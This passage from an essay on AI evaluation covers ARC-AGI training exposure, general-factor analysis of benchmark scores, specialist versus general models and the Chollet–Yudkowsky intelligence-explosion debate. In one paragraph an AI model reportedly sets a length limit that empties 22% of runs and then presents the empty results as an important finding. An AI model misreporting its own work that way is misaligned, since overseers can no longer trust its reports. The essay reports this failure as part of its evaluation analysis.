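There is good evidence that training can improve skill at the grid puzzles. Faisal reports that a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of the size of GPT-3, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. It can't have drawn on a large language model's general knowledge, so most of its skill presumably came from its design and from practice on similar puzzles. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC, the program from the previous section that trains only on the puzzle it is solving, scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2 and between 20% and 34% on ARC-AGI-1.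 The two programs differ in other ways, so the gap of about 30 points on ARC-AGI-2 is only a rough guide to how much practice on similar puzzles raises scores.

Leading models also appear to have had such practice. While ARC Prize was testing Google's Gemini 3 on grid puzzles, the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. These are the colours the test uses, but the prompt gave only the numbers and did not mention ARC-AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as a sign that leading models have had the kind of mass puzzle training described in the last section, whether or not their developers meant to prepare them for the test.

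The colour codes are weaker evidence than they may seem. Thousands of web pages discuss the public puzzles, so a large model has very likely come across the codes. Knowing them doesn't solve a puzzle, and it doesn't show that the model had seen any of the hidden ones. It shows that the model had some exposure to ARC-AGI, but not how much that exposure raised its score.

The evidence is even weaker for ARC-AGI-3, since nobody has published anything like the Gemini example for its games. But developers did have the opportunity to train on similar games. The interface and the list of Core Knowledge assumptions are public, and a company could build thousands of its own games from them in six months. OpenAI cared about the result, since its *GPT-6 Astra* announces near the top that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The designers' check for novelty wouldn't prevent such training, because they could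 compare their games only with one another and with games they knew about.

The competition results show that preparing for the test works. People built the entries specifically for this contest, and the best three scored above 59% on hidden games with far less computing power than the big companies have. The foundation's official results are meant for models that nobody has specially prepared, but the foundation can't inspect a commercial model's training data and promises to discount such preparation only "to the extent possible".

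Still, the competition entries could not have prepared by memorising answers, because the hidden games were new to them and they had to learn how each one worked. Training on thousands of small games may produce a system that is good at learning small games, which would be real learning ability within a narrow scope. Such a system would not necessarily learn an unfamiliar laboratory procedure or a new card game as efficiently.

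Exposure probably explains a substantial part of the high scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, since a very small specialised model can achieve so much on them. On ARC-AGI-3, there is more direct support for efficient learning as the explanation, because Astra's moves and reasoning both fit it. It is unknown how much of Astra's ability to learn efficiently came from practice on similar games.

### What would decide between them

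Developers could provide the most useful information by disclosing how many ARC-like puzzles and games they used in training, whether these included the 25 public games, and how they made the rest. ARC Prize could then use its own novelty check to compare a sample of the developer's games with the hidden ones. This comparison would matter because even a model trained on a million games might not have seen any that were close to those in the test.

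The developer would also have to train a second version of the model without the practice, because a count of games wouldn't show how much the practice helped. If the original scores 99% on the hidden games, a score of 95% for the second version would mean that practice on similar games explains very little of the result, while a score of 20% would mean that it explains most of it. Training a large model twice is expensive, but if the model practised on the games in a late stage of training, the developer would have to repeat only that stage. Versions trained on 0, 100 and 10,000 games would be better still, because they would show how quickly the benefit grows with the number of games.

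Outsiders can't do this, but they can change the format. They could keep the Core Knowledge and replace the square grid and familiar keys with, for example, sequences of sounds or a network of connected rooms. People should also take the new test, since the format may simply be harder. If Astra still leads the median person by as much, it has learned something broader than how to play ARC games. If people do about as well as before and Astra falls far behind them, its earlier lead depended on the format.

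The records of play could also help show whether an agent learned a level's rules or already knew them. For each level, ARC Prize estimates the fewest actions needed by someone who knows the rules, and records the fewest that any first-time player used. The difference is roughly the number of actions it takes to find out how the level works. Suppose an expert needs 8 actions, the best newcomer took 14 and the median newcomer took 20. An agent that takes 15 looks like a very good learner, while one that takes 8, on level after level, looks as if it knew the rules in advance. Both get the same score because both exceed the cap of 1.15.

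This check would work best on levels that introduce a new mechanic, since on other levels a good learner may have nothing left to find out. It would also need many levels, because a correct guess on one level could be luck.

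## Whether scores on different tests reflect one general capability

Language models that do well on one test usually do well on others, and a single number per model can summarise most of the differences in their scores. Psychologists found a similar pattern in people more than a century ago, and many took it as evidence of general intelligence. But the pattern has several possible causes, and its strength depends on which tests and models are compared.

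### Extracting a general factor

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. These invented scores show how to find one:

| | Maths | Coding | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Model 3 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Model 4 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Model 5 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

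The same models come first and last on every test, but the order of the other three varies. Scores on each pair of tests have a correlation of 0.7. A correlation of 1 would mean that the gaps between the models' scores are in the same proportions on both tests, and 0 would mean that the scores don't rise or fall together at all.

Principal component analysis puts the tests on a common scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. Variance is based on the squared distances of scores from their average. The three tests here have the same spread and are equally correlated with each other, so the best weights are equal, and the first component ranks the models by their plain average. The squared distances from the average of 50 add up to 1,000 for each test, or 3,000 for all three. If each model's average replaces its three scores, the total is 2,400, so the first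 component accounts for 80% of the variance.

When every pair of K tests has the same positive correlation r, the share is:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Here that is (1 + 2 × 0.7) / 3, or 80% again. Factor analysis, a related method, counts only the variance the tests share, and gives 70% for the same table. Percentages from studies that used different methods are therefore only roughly comparable.

The remaining 20% comes from models 2, 3 and 4. They all average 50, but model 2 is the best of them at law, model 3 at coding and model 4 at maths.

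### Spearman and Thomson

In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He explained this by a single general intelligence, which he called g. John Carroll later placed g at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as acquired knowledge and reasoning about new problems below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises the evidence since Spearman. A single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human scores. Independently designed sets of tests give almost the same g, with correlations above 0.95, and g predicts success at school and work.

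Krakauer distinguishes g as a statistical regularity from g as a cause, such as the "mental energy" Spearman had in mind. Test scores establish only the regularity. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that many small abilities could produce this regularity if different tests drew on overlapping sets of them.

Suppose people have four unrelated abilities, w, x, y and z, and the score on each of four tests is the sum of three of them: wxy, wxz, wyz and xyz. Any two tests share two of their three abilities, so their correlation is 2/3. By the formula above, the first component accounts for (1 + 3 × 2/3) / 4, or 75%, of the variance, even though no single ability contributes to all four tests.

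One general ability would produce the same correlations, so no analysis of them can show which account is right. But training would have different effects under the two accounts. Someone who improves only at w will score higher on three of the tests and the same on xyz, whereas improving a single ability that drives all the tests would raise all four scores.

### The factor in language models

Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied factor analysis to the scores of 29 language models on HELM, a collection of tests from Stanford University. They found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

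Most later studies found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor and a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. In 2026 *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Krakauer each found a single factor:

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance from the general factor |
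|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These shares are higher than the usual 40–60% for people, but this doesn't show that models are more general than people, because the samples mix old, weak models with new, strong ones. A psychologist who tested five-year-olds and adults together would also find very high correlations, because the adults would do better at almost everything.

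### How the choice of models affects the factor

In the invented table, the general factor disappears if models 1 and 5 are removed, even though the tests stay the same. The remaining three models have the same average score, and among them each pair of tests has a correlation of −0.5.

Release dates have a similar effect in real data. Krakauer found that a steady upward trend over time accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance on each of the five tests. With this trend removed, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations remained positive. So comparing old models with new ones doesn't fully explain the factor. Removing the trend doesn't correct for size, though, and a company's flagship will usually outscore the small, cheap model it releases on the same day.

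Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened as models have specialised. On four tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. He acknowledges that four models are too few to support the claim. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the tests were unrelated.

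He also cites as evidence that most correlations between the five tests turn negative once he removes the general factor, with an average of −0.24. But this happens almost automatically, because a model that does better than its overall level on one test must do worse than it on others. For five tests with about equal weights and equal remaining variance, the average correlation has to be −1/4. The particular pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics remained positively correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with coding, which suggests two groups of skills beneath the general factor.

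### Epoch's index

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the best-known single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index places models and tests on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles the way examiners estimate the ability of students who sat different papers. In simplified form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. For a test with a difficulty of 150 and an s of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 88%. A computer finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the known results. Models that have never taken the same test can therefore be compared through other models and tests.

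The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The index is meant to be linear, so that a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of these steps comes from the statistical model's assumptions, as with IQ. A different curve could rank the AI models in the same order but make recent progress look faster or slower.

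One justification for the index is that models rank similarly on different tests, with a median rank correlation of 0.73. Rankings on mathematics and coding tests, for example, correlate nearly as strongly as rankings on tests within one subject. But Epoch AI warns that a wide range of model release dates raises such correlations. One of the tests has scores for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

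### What remains after the main factor

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the differences that a single score leaves out. The analysis uses tests created since 2023 and fills in missing results with estimates from similar models. The first component accounts for about half the variance in scores and gives positive weight to all the main tests.

A second component is only borderline significant but easy to interpret. Models score high on it if they are good, relative to their overall level, at operating computers and completing long office tasks, and low if they are better at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

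The pattern seems to have lasted. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the overall index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. Fable leads by 167 to 164 on the software version, while Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version. A company's priorities can apparently affect what its models are good at, even when their overall scores are close to a competitor's.

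### What the factor says about general intelligence

A general factor is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because the tests are a small, selected sample of all possible tests. Suppose the maths, coding and law tests consist of yes/no questions, and we add an opposite version of each with right and wrong answers swapped. Model 5 scores 70 on the original tests and 30 on the opposite ones, while model 1 scores 30 and 70. All five models now average 50. One component still accounts for 80% of the variance, but it gives three tests positive weights and three negative weights, so it no longer measures general capability.

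No benchmark includes the opposite tests, because nobody has any use for them. The factor therefore fits the scope thesis well. Within the range of tasks that people choose to test, being better at one tends to go with being better at others. The factor doesn't support the universal-measure thesis, which needs a correct weighting over all environments. It also doesn't refute the no-generality thesis, whose supporters can point out that people selected the tests from tasks that people can do.

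The choice of tests matters even when all of them are useful. In Krakauer's data, scores on a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge had a correlation of only 0.04. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that a factor study needs tests covering most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and AI may need a different one. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, while Ilić and Gignac found one, and the blog attributes this disagreement partly to the lack of such a set.

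A factor also can't reveal a weakness that all models share, because it describes only differences between models. For instance, the leading models all scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so the test could hardly affect their order on any index, even though people could manage most of its games.

### One ability, or many that improve together

Epoch AI contrasts two explanations of the main factor in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

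Scores on different tests could be correlated because some companies spend more than others, even if the tests share no underlying ability. Suppose skill at law depends only on legal training data and skill at chemistry depends only on chemistry data. A company with a large budget can buy more of both, so its models will beat a small company's at both subjects. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Larger models usually also train on more data, so this result fits either a shared ability or separate skills that improve with spending. Krakauer adds that most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and share the same basic design.

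The "Claudiness" component is weak evidence for the contingent view, as Epoch AI says, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be better evidence, since developers would have less reason to buy data for each industry if skills transferred freely. But they might be buying it because it also improves performance on other tasks.

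An experiment could distinguish these explanations better than more correlations would. A developer could train copies of one model on different subjects, with equal data and compute, and then test every copy on all the subjects. If training on law raised chemistry scores almost as much as training on chemistry did, that would support a single ability. If each copy improved only at its own subject, the general factor would have to come from developers improving many skills at once. If each copy improved only at its own subject and related ones, that would fit Thomson's theory of overlapping abilities.

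### Level on the index but not at work

Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines a score as the share of the requirements for a human employee that the model's work meets. Epoch could hand over a task only if the model scored 100%. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

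Some of the failures were serious. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of runs returned nothing, and then presented the empty results as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person who met 65% of the requirements while making errors like this would have to redo the work.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared six models, including the two at the top of the index, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. These two were roughly level on the index, but Astra averaged 65% on tasks from Epoch's work, 17 points below Fable. Neither met the standard for employees on any task. If the two rounds are comparable, the newer version of Astra was no better at this work than the older one, even though it had kept pace with Fable on the index.

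A gap of this size is compatible with a strong general factor. Suppose the factor accounts for 75% of the variance on a work test, and models' scores have a standard deviation (roughly, their typical distance from the average) of 20 points. The remaining 25% of the variance has a standard deviation of 10 points. If two models tie on the general factor, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 14 points (10 × √2), so a gap of 17 points would be quite ordinary. The index can therefore summarize many models well and still be a poor guide to which of two leading models is better at a particular job.

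Epoch's tasks aren't a universal standard either, since they come from one research organisation. Astra leads on other tests of professional work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) ranks it first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology, finance and law, although it considers Astra bad at software engineering. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues chose fields where they expect advanced AI to have the most impact, and they criticise other tests for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Astra also leads by 5.5 points on one of the tests they criticise, Agents' Last Exam, according to OpenAI results reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

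Like agents A and B in the first section, Astra and Fable swap ranks when the tasks change. The most useful test for a buyer is the one with tasks most like the buyer's own.

### Profiles of abilities

Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose replacing the single score with a profile of a model's abilities. They rate each task by how much it demands of each ability, such as reasoning or specialist knowledge. They then use a model's past successes and failures to estimate how much demand it can handle for each ability, and use this profile to predict whether it will succeed at a new task.

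Suppose one model can usually handle demands up to level 4 in reasoning and level 2 in knowledge, while another has the opposite profile. The first model should solve a logic puzzle that requires level 4 reasoning and level 1 knowledge, and the second should fail. The reverse should be true for a question about an obscure statute that requires level 1 reasoning and level 4 knowledge. Both models average 3, so a prediction based on the average would be the same for both.

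Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (October 2025) also propose a profile of abilities, but compare it with that of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the research tradition that includes Carroll's hierarchy, divide it into ten areas and give each area 10% of the total score. Aguilera Briones describes the profile of current systems as "jagged", with strong results in areas that depend on knowledge and a critical weakness in storing long-term memories.

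Unlike factor analysis, Zhou and colleagues' method relies on raters judging a task's demands reliably and on scales that include every ability that matters. If a model fails a task for a reason that no scale covers, such as a confusing file format, the prediction will be wrong. But anyone can find these errors by comparing the predictions with results on new tasks. The method also works for a single model, while estimating a general factor requires many models, and adding new ones to the sample can change the factor.

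Hendrycks and colleagues assume that a list of abilities derived from research on people is also the right list for machines. A person who knows a lot about law must have a working long-term memory, because they needed it to learn the law. A language model can have the same knowledge from training and still retain nothing from a conversation once it ends. Testing memory separately reveals this weakness, but a machine may also have weaknesses so rare in people that no test designed for people measures them.

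Equal weights can hide weaknesses even in the areas that the list includes. A model with full marks in nine areas and none in long-term memory would get 90%, although it couldn't do a job that required remembering what happened last week. A reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues reports that GPT-5's score falls from 57% to about 24% under a rule that penalises uneven profiles. The ten scores are the same under both rules, so anyone who publishes the total should publish them too.

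### What a benchmark report must state

Readers can interpret a ranking only if they know which tasks it covers, how the testers chose them and how much each one counts. Testers can also change the selection after testing begins. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. Removing it makes sense for a test of what AI can't yet do, but it also lowers the average score, so readers who want to know how much of Epoch's work AI can do need to know about the removal.

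The report also has to describe each model's test conditions, including its harness, reasoning setting, cost and any missing tasks. In the Agents' Last Exam comparison, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine where a fallback model had taken over. The two models also ran at different reasoning settings. Readers can't tell how much these differences contributed to the 5.5-point gap unless the report gives results for the 113 shared tasks at similar cost.

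A report that combines several tests into one number should also give the separate scores and the typical error when that number is used to predict scores on other tests. If the number is based on correlations, the report should also list the models and their release dates, and show whether the result holds among recent models of similar size. Developers should disclose any training on tasks similar to those in the tests, as they should for ARC-AGI.

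With this information, someone can check the claim that "Astra and Fable are equally capable." The two scored about the same on Epoch's index in November 2026, but Fable scored 17 points higher on a set of tasks from Epoch's own office. A law firm would learn little from either result about which model to use for contracts. It would do better to try both on a few dozen contracts its lawyers have already reviewed.

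## From no free lunch to limits on future AI

Several writers argue that because intelligence depends on its environment, there are limits on what AI can become. In 2017 Chollet argued that AI would not set off runaway growth in its own intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues predict that specialised systems will beat general ones, and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith hold that no machine will ever have general intelligence. Each argument depends on premises about the world that no theorem proves.

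### Chollet's argument against an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which an AI slightly better than people at designing AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until machines far exceed human abilities. Chollet's essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) argues that this won't happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 1998 coined the term "seed AI" for the first such system, answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.)

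As Yudkowsky quotes it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems.
2. Intelligence is therefore always specialised for particular problems and situations. An octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human at being human.
3. What people can achieve now depends mainly on their environment, including tools and culture, because the environment is the bottleneck and the brain isn't.
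4. Self-improving systems such as science already exist, and they progress steadily because each improvement meets new bottlenecks.
5. A better artificial brain would therefore not set off an explosion.

The no-free-lunch theorems support the first premise if every problem counts equally. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers that result trivial, and complained that citing it to show anything useful about the limits of AI is "not a promising sign". The theorems imply that a program for improving AI has to rely on assumptions about which designs will work, but human researchers have to do that too, and they have improved AI a great deal.

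Yudkowsky answers the second premise with a series of rules for predicting coin tosses, each more general than the one before. The first always gives heads a probability of 73%. The second is Laplace's rule of succession:

probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance of heads on the next toss. It soon does nearly as well as the first rule on a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, and it can also learn that another coin lands heads 7% of the time. People are more general still, because they notice when the sequence heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, while Laplace's rule only learns that a third of the tosses are heads. Solomonoff's predictor would find any pattern that a short program can produce.

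The more general rules do only slightly worse on patternless data. Laplace's rule loses about 5 bits more than someone who always says 50% if 500 of 1,000 tosses are heads, but about 154 bits less if 730 are. So the second premise is true in the sense that every rule relies on some assumption, but in a world as orderly as ours, that assumption can be broad enough to cover a huge range of situations.

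Chollet also asks whether a human brain in an octopus's body would even learn to use its eight limbs. Yudkowsky replies that a built-in bias may only slow learning down. A predictor that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails also begins at 73%. After 1,000 tosses of the 7% coin, it would give heads a probability of 13%, which is still slightly too high but much closer. It is an empirical question whether the parts of the brain that control movement are like this predictor or like the fixed rule. But people have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which evolution did not prepare them to do.

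His best reply is that the argument would also rule out the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Both species have specialised brains and depend on their surroundings, yet only humans have walked on the Moon, where neither evolved. Chollet could answer that astronauts owe this to culture, since no individual could have built the rocket. But a chimpanzee raised among humans would not learn engineering, so the brain matters as well. The example shows that a better brain can make an enormous difference outside the environment it evolved in, but not that the difference can appear quickly, because the human advantage took millions of years of evolution and thousands of years of culture to develop.

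Speed depends on the third and fourth premises. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster but who can't do new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that progress might be 50 times as fast, since they would still have to wait for computers. The speedup depends heavily on how much of a project's time is spent waiting. If waiting takes up 2% of the time, thinking 1,000 times faster shortens the project by a factor of about 48. At 20%, the factor is only about 5. The no-free-lunch theorems don't determine this percentage, so someone would have to measure it in actual research.

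Chollet supports the fourth premise with the example of physics, which he thinks made about as much progress from 1900 to 1950 as from 1950 to 2000. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science and blames bureaucracy for its failure to speed up, but he objects that the world economy has grown exponentially. This is a good counterexample to Chollet's claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially in practice, but a poor precedent for an explosion, because an economy that grows by 3% a year takes 23 years to double.

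Chollet also argues from the fact that exceptionally intelligent people rarely gain exceptional power over the world. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains have nearly the same design, so differences between people reveal little about what other designs could do. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days by playing against itself and became far better than any human. No person could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and beaten the masters. The example refutes the idea that the best human marks the limit. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly and play millions of games, while many scientific experiments can't be sped up this way.

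In 2019 Chollet wrote that there is no reason to assume human learning efficiency is an upper limit. He accepted that people might build systems with greater generalization power or a broader scope than humans, and said such systems would be more intelligent than humans. This is compatible with his 2017 conclusion, because machines could surpass people gradually. But it means the case against an intelligence explosion has to rest on bottlenecks and rates of progress, and the relativity of intelligence adds very little to it.

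### The prediction that specialists will win

Goldfeder and colleagues don't deny that AI can surpass people. They predict that specialised systems will do so, and that an AI which folds both proteins and laundry is unlikely to match a specialist at either. Their argument has four steps:

1. A learning method does well when its assumptions fit its tasks.
2. Energy, memory and computing power are finite, so work on one task takes resources from others.
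3. Training on several tasks can make a system worse at each of them, because the tasks compete for the same parameters or pull them in different directions. Researchers call this negative transfer.
4. A system that concentrates on one task will therefore outperform one that also covers unrelated tasks.

The no-free-lunch theorems support only the first step. They don't imply that getting better at one useful task means getting worse at another.

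For the second step, Goldfeder and colleagues point out that if a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. That is a good objection to a system meant to do everything computable. But the number of tasks people want done is finite, and training on one can help with another. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and a dollar of training on any other task helps as much as one cent of training on the task itself. A specialist trained for $1 million easily beats a general system with the same total budget, which gets the equivalent of about $11,000 of training per task. But if the developers of all 1,000 specialists pool their money to train one general system, it gets the equivalent of about $11 million per task. A company that sells one model to everybody is closer to the pooled case.

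Negative transfer would reduce that figure, and could make the general system worse than the specialist. How often this happens depends on the tasks and the system's size. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a general model with no avoidable error on a mixture of tasks matches every specialist on the specialist's own task. Avoidable error can't be negative, so if it averages zero over the tasks, it must be zero on each. Breadth therefore hurts performance only when a system has too little capacity or training to eliminate avoidable error. Real systems never quite eliminate it, so experiments are needed to measure how much breadth hurts them.

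Goldfeder and colleagues' main empirical example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which was far more accurate than earlier methods. AlphaFold shows that specialising can work extremely well, but not that breadth would have hurt, because the example doesn't include a general system trained with the same data and computing power.

They also say their view is compatible with Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. They think the designers of future protein systems will need to know less about proteins, but that the systems will still benefit from working only on proteins.

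### Direct comparisons of specialists and generalists

The fairest comparisons start with two models of the same size and give one of them extra training in a field. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested 61 models on medical benchmarks and ranked them by win rate, roughly the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. On questions with checkable answers, Google's general model Gemma 3 27B scored 0.461 and its medical version, MedGemma 27B, scored 0.502. *Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters trained on sport and fitness beat a general model of the same size in all six areas tested, even when only the general model had received further training for the specific tasks.

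Extra training in a field doesn't always help. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B understood medical jargon less well than the general version, and was more overconfident about it. When a specialist model does perform better, its advantage may come from facts that a general model could look up. According to *MedMeta* (2026), MedGemma wrote better conclusions than Gemma about sets of medical studies when both relied on what they had learned in training. When both were given relevant source material, they did not differ significantly.

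A buyer, however, can choose a model of any size, and the largest general models usually beat the specialists on medical tests. In Warner and colleagues' ranking for checkable questions, the general-purpose Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 0.663, while the best medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 0.598. Baichuan M3 did better on open-ended questions, coming third behind two versions of GPT-5. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of every medical model, including MedGemma 27B at 5.9%.

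Newer general models can outperform older specialists even without being much larger. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that medical training improved two small models by about 17% and 20%, but Qwen3-8B, a general model without such training, had the highest average in the comparison. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), four science models averaged 25.0%, while 24 general models averaged 37.3%, though the paper warns that differences in size and training could explain the gap. Results like these are evidence about which models people should use now, but they can't show the effect of specialisation alone.

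A comparison in biology separates training on a task from concentrating on it. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a model from Shanghai AI Laboratory with a trillion parameters, which its developers trained on more than 100 scientific tasks as well as general text and images. They compared it with a specialist called Biology-Instruction on 21 tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins:

| Model | Trained on this biological data? | Average score |
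|---|---|---|
| Biology-Instruction (specialist) | yes | 39.2 |
| Intern-S1-Pro (broad) | yes | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (general) | not specially | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (general) | not specially | 10.2 |

Intern-S1-Pro beat the specialist on 17 of the 21 tasks, though its lead falls from 13 points to 8 without two protein tasks. Its breadth didn't prevent this improvement but may not have caused it, since it is also a much larger model and its developers had rewritten the data in more fluent language. The low scores of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro support a weaker claim, that a system needs suitable training to do well at unusual tasks.

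Image models show a similar pattern. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long et al., 2026) describes Vision Banana, an image generator given a little training on standard vision tasks. In one test, models label every pixel in street photographs as road, person, sky and so on. Without training on that test's own photographs, Vision Banana scored 69.9 and the specialist SAM 3 scored 65.2. A specialist that had trained on them scored 84.2.

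A model that closely fits one kind of data can do worse when the data change. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) found that specialist models were better at judging depth in standard photographs, but general image generators were better at outlining objects in manga and other stylised pictures. For a fixed camera on a production line, a specialist model may still be the better choice.

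In programming contests, the advantage has shifted between specialised and general models. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a model that used strategies people had designed for the contest. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that o3, a later general model, scored higher on the same six problems without those strategies. It had learned similar strategies in training, such as writing a slow but reliable program to check a fast one. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a model specialised for contests that beat the highest human score at the 2026 Olympiad. These two results involve different models and different years, so they don't settle whether specialised or general training is better.

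Mathematics is a harder case for the prediction. *Intern-S1-Pro* reports that GPT-5.2 got full marks on the 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, and Gemini 3 Pro got 95%. By July 2026, as noted earlier, GPT-5.6 was good enough to explore open problems. These models reached a high level in mathematics even though they also write code and answer questions about law. Their developers may have trained them heavily on mathematics, but didn't have to build a system that does only mathematics.

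Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that such models are specialised inside. They allow that a broad system might match a protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending each query to a suitable part of the network. Intern-S1-Pro works this way and uses only about 22 billion of its trillion parameters at a time. But if a single model covering a hundred fields counts as evidence for specialisation, hardly any result could count against the prediction. The prediction is easier to test as a claim about separate systems with equal size, data and computing power. The fitness and MedGemma results support that claim, but the jargon result doesn't.

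People can also use both kinds of system together. In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined general language models with medical specialist models on three clinical tasks, and the combination did significantly better than either kind alone. This fits Goldfeder and colleagues' recommendation to compose specialists into larger systems where necessary. But the general model is also one of the components, so the result doesn't favor using specialists alone.

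### Landgrebe and Smith on non-ergodic environments

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, draw the most sweeping conclusion, that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. Their argument depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. For example, rolling one die a million times gives the same average as rolling a million dice once, about 3.5.

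They illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses one ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original stake. If players start with $100 each, their expected average after 100 rounds is about $13,000 because a few win enormous amounts, while the typical player has 52 cents. The process is non-ergodic because the average over all players doesn't describe what happens to one player over time.

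The argument that they build on this has the following steps:

1. A system's results in training guarantee good results in use only if both sets of data come from the same distribution.
2. Human intelligence and its environment are complex and non-ergodic, so the data in use will always differ from the training data.
3. Nobody can therefore obtain a mathematical model that captures them adequately.
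4. Computers can only carry out mathematical models.
5. So no machine can have general intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith take the first premise from statistical learning theory. The no-free-lunch theorems support a similar claim, since they show that past data guarantee nothing about unseen cases without an assumption connecting the two. But a system without such a guarantee won't necessarily fail. A language model may handle a new kind of contract well even though nobody could have proved in advance that it would.

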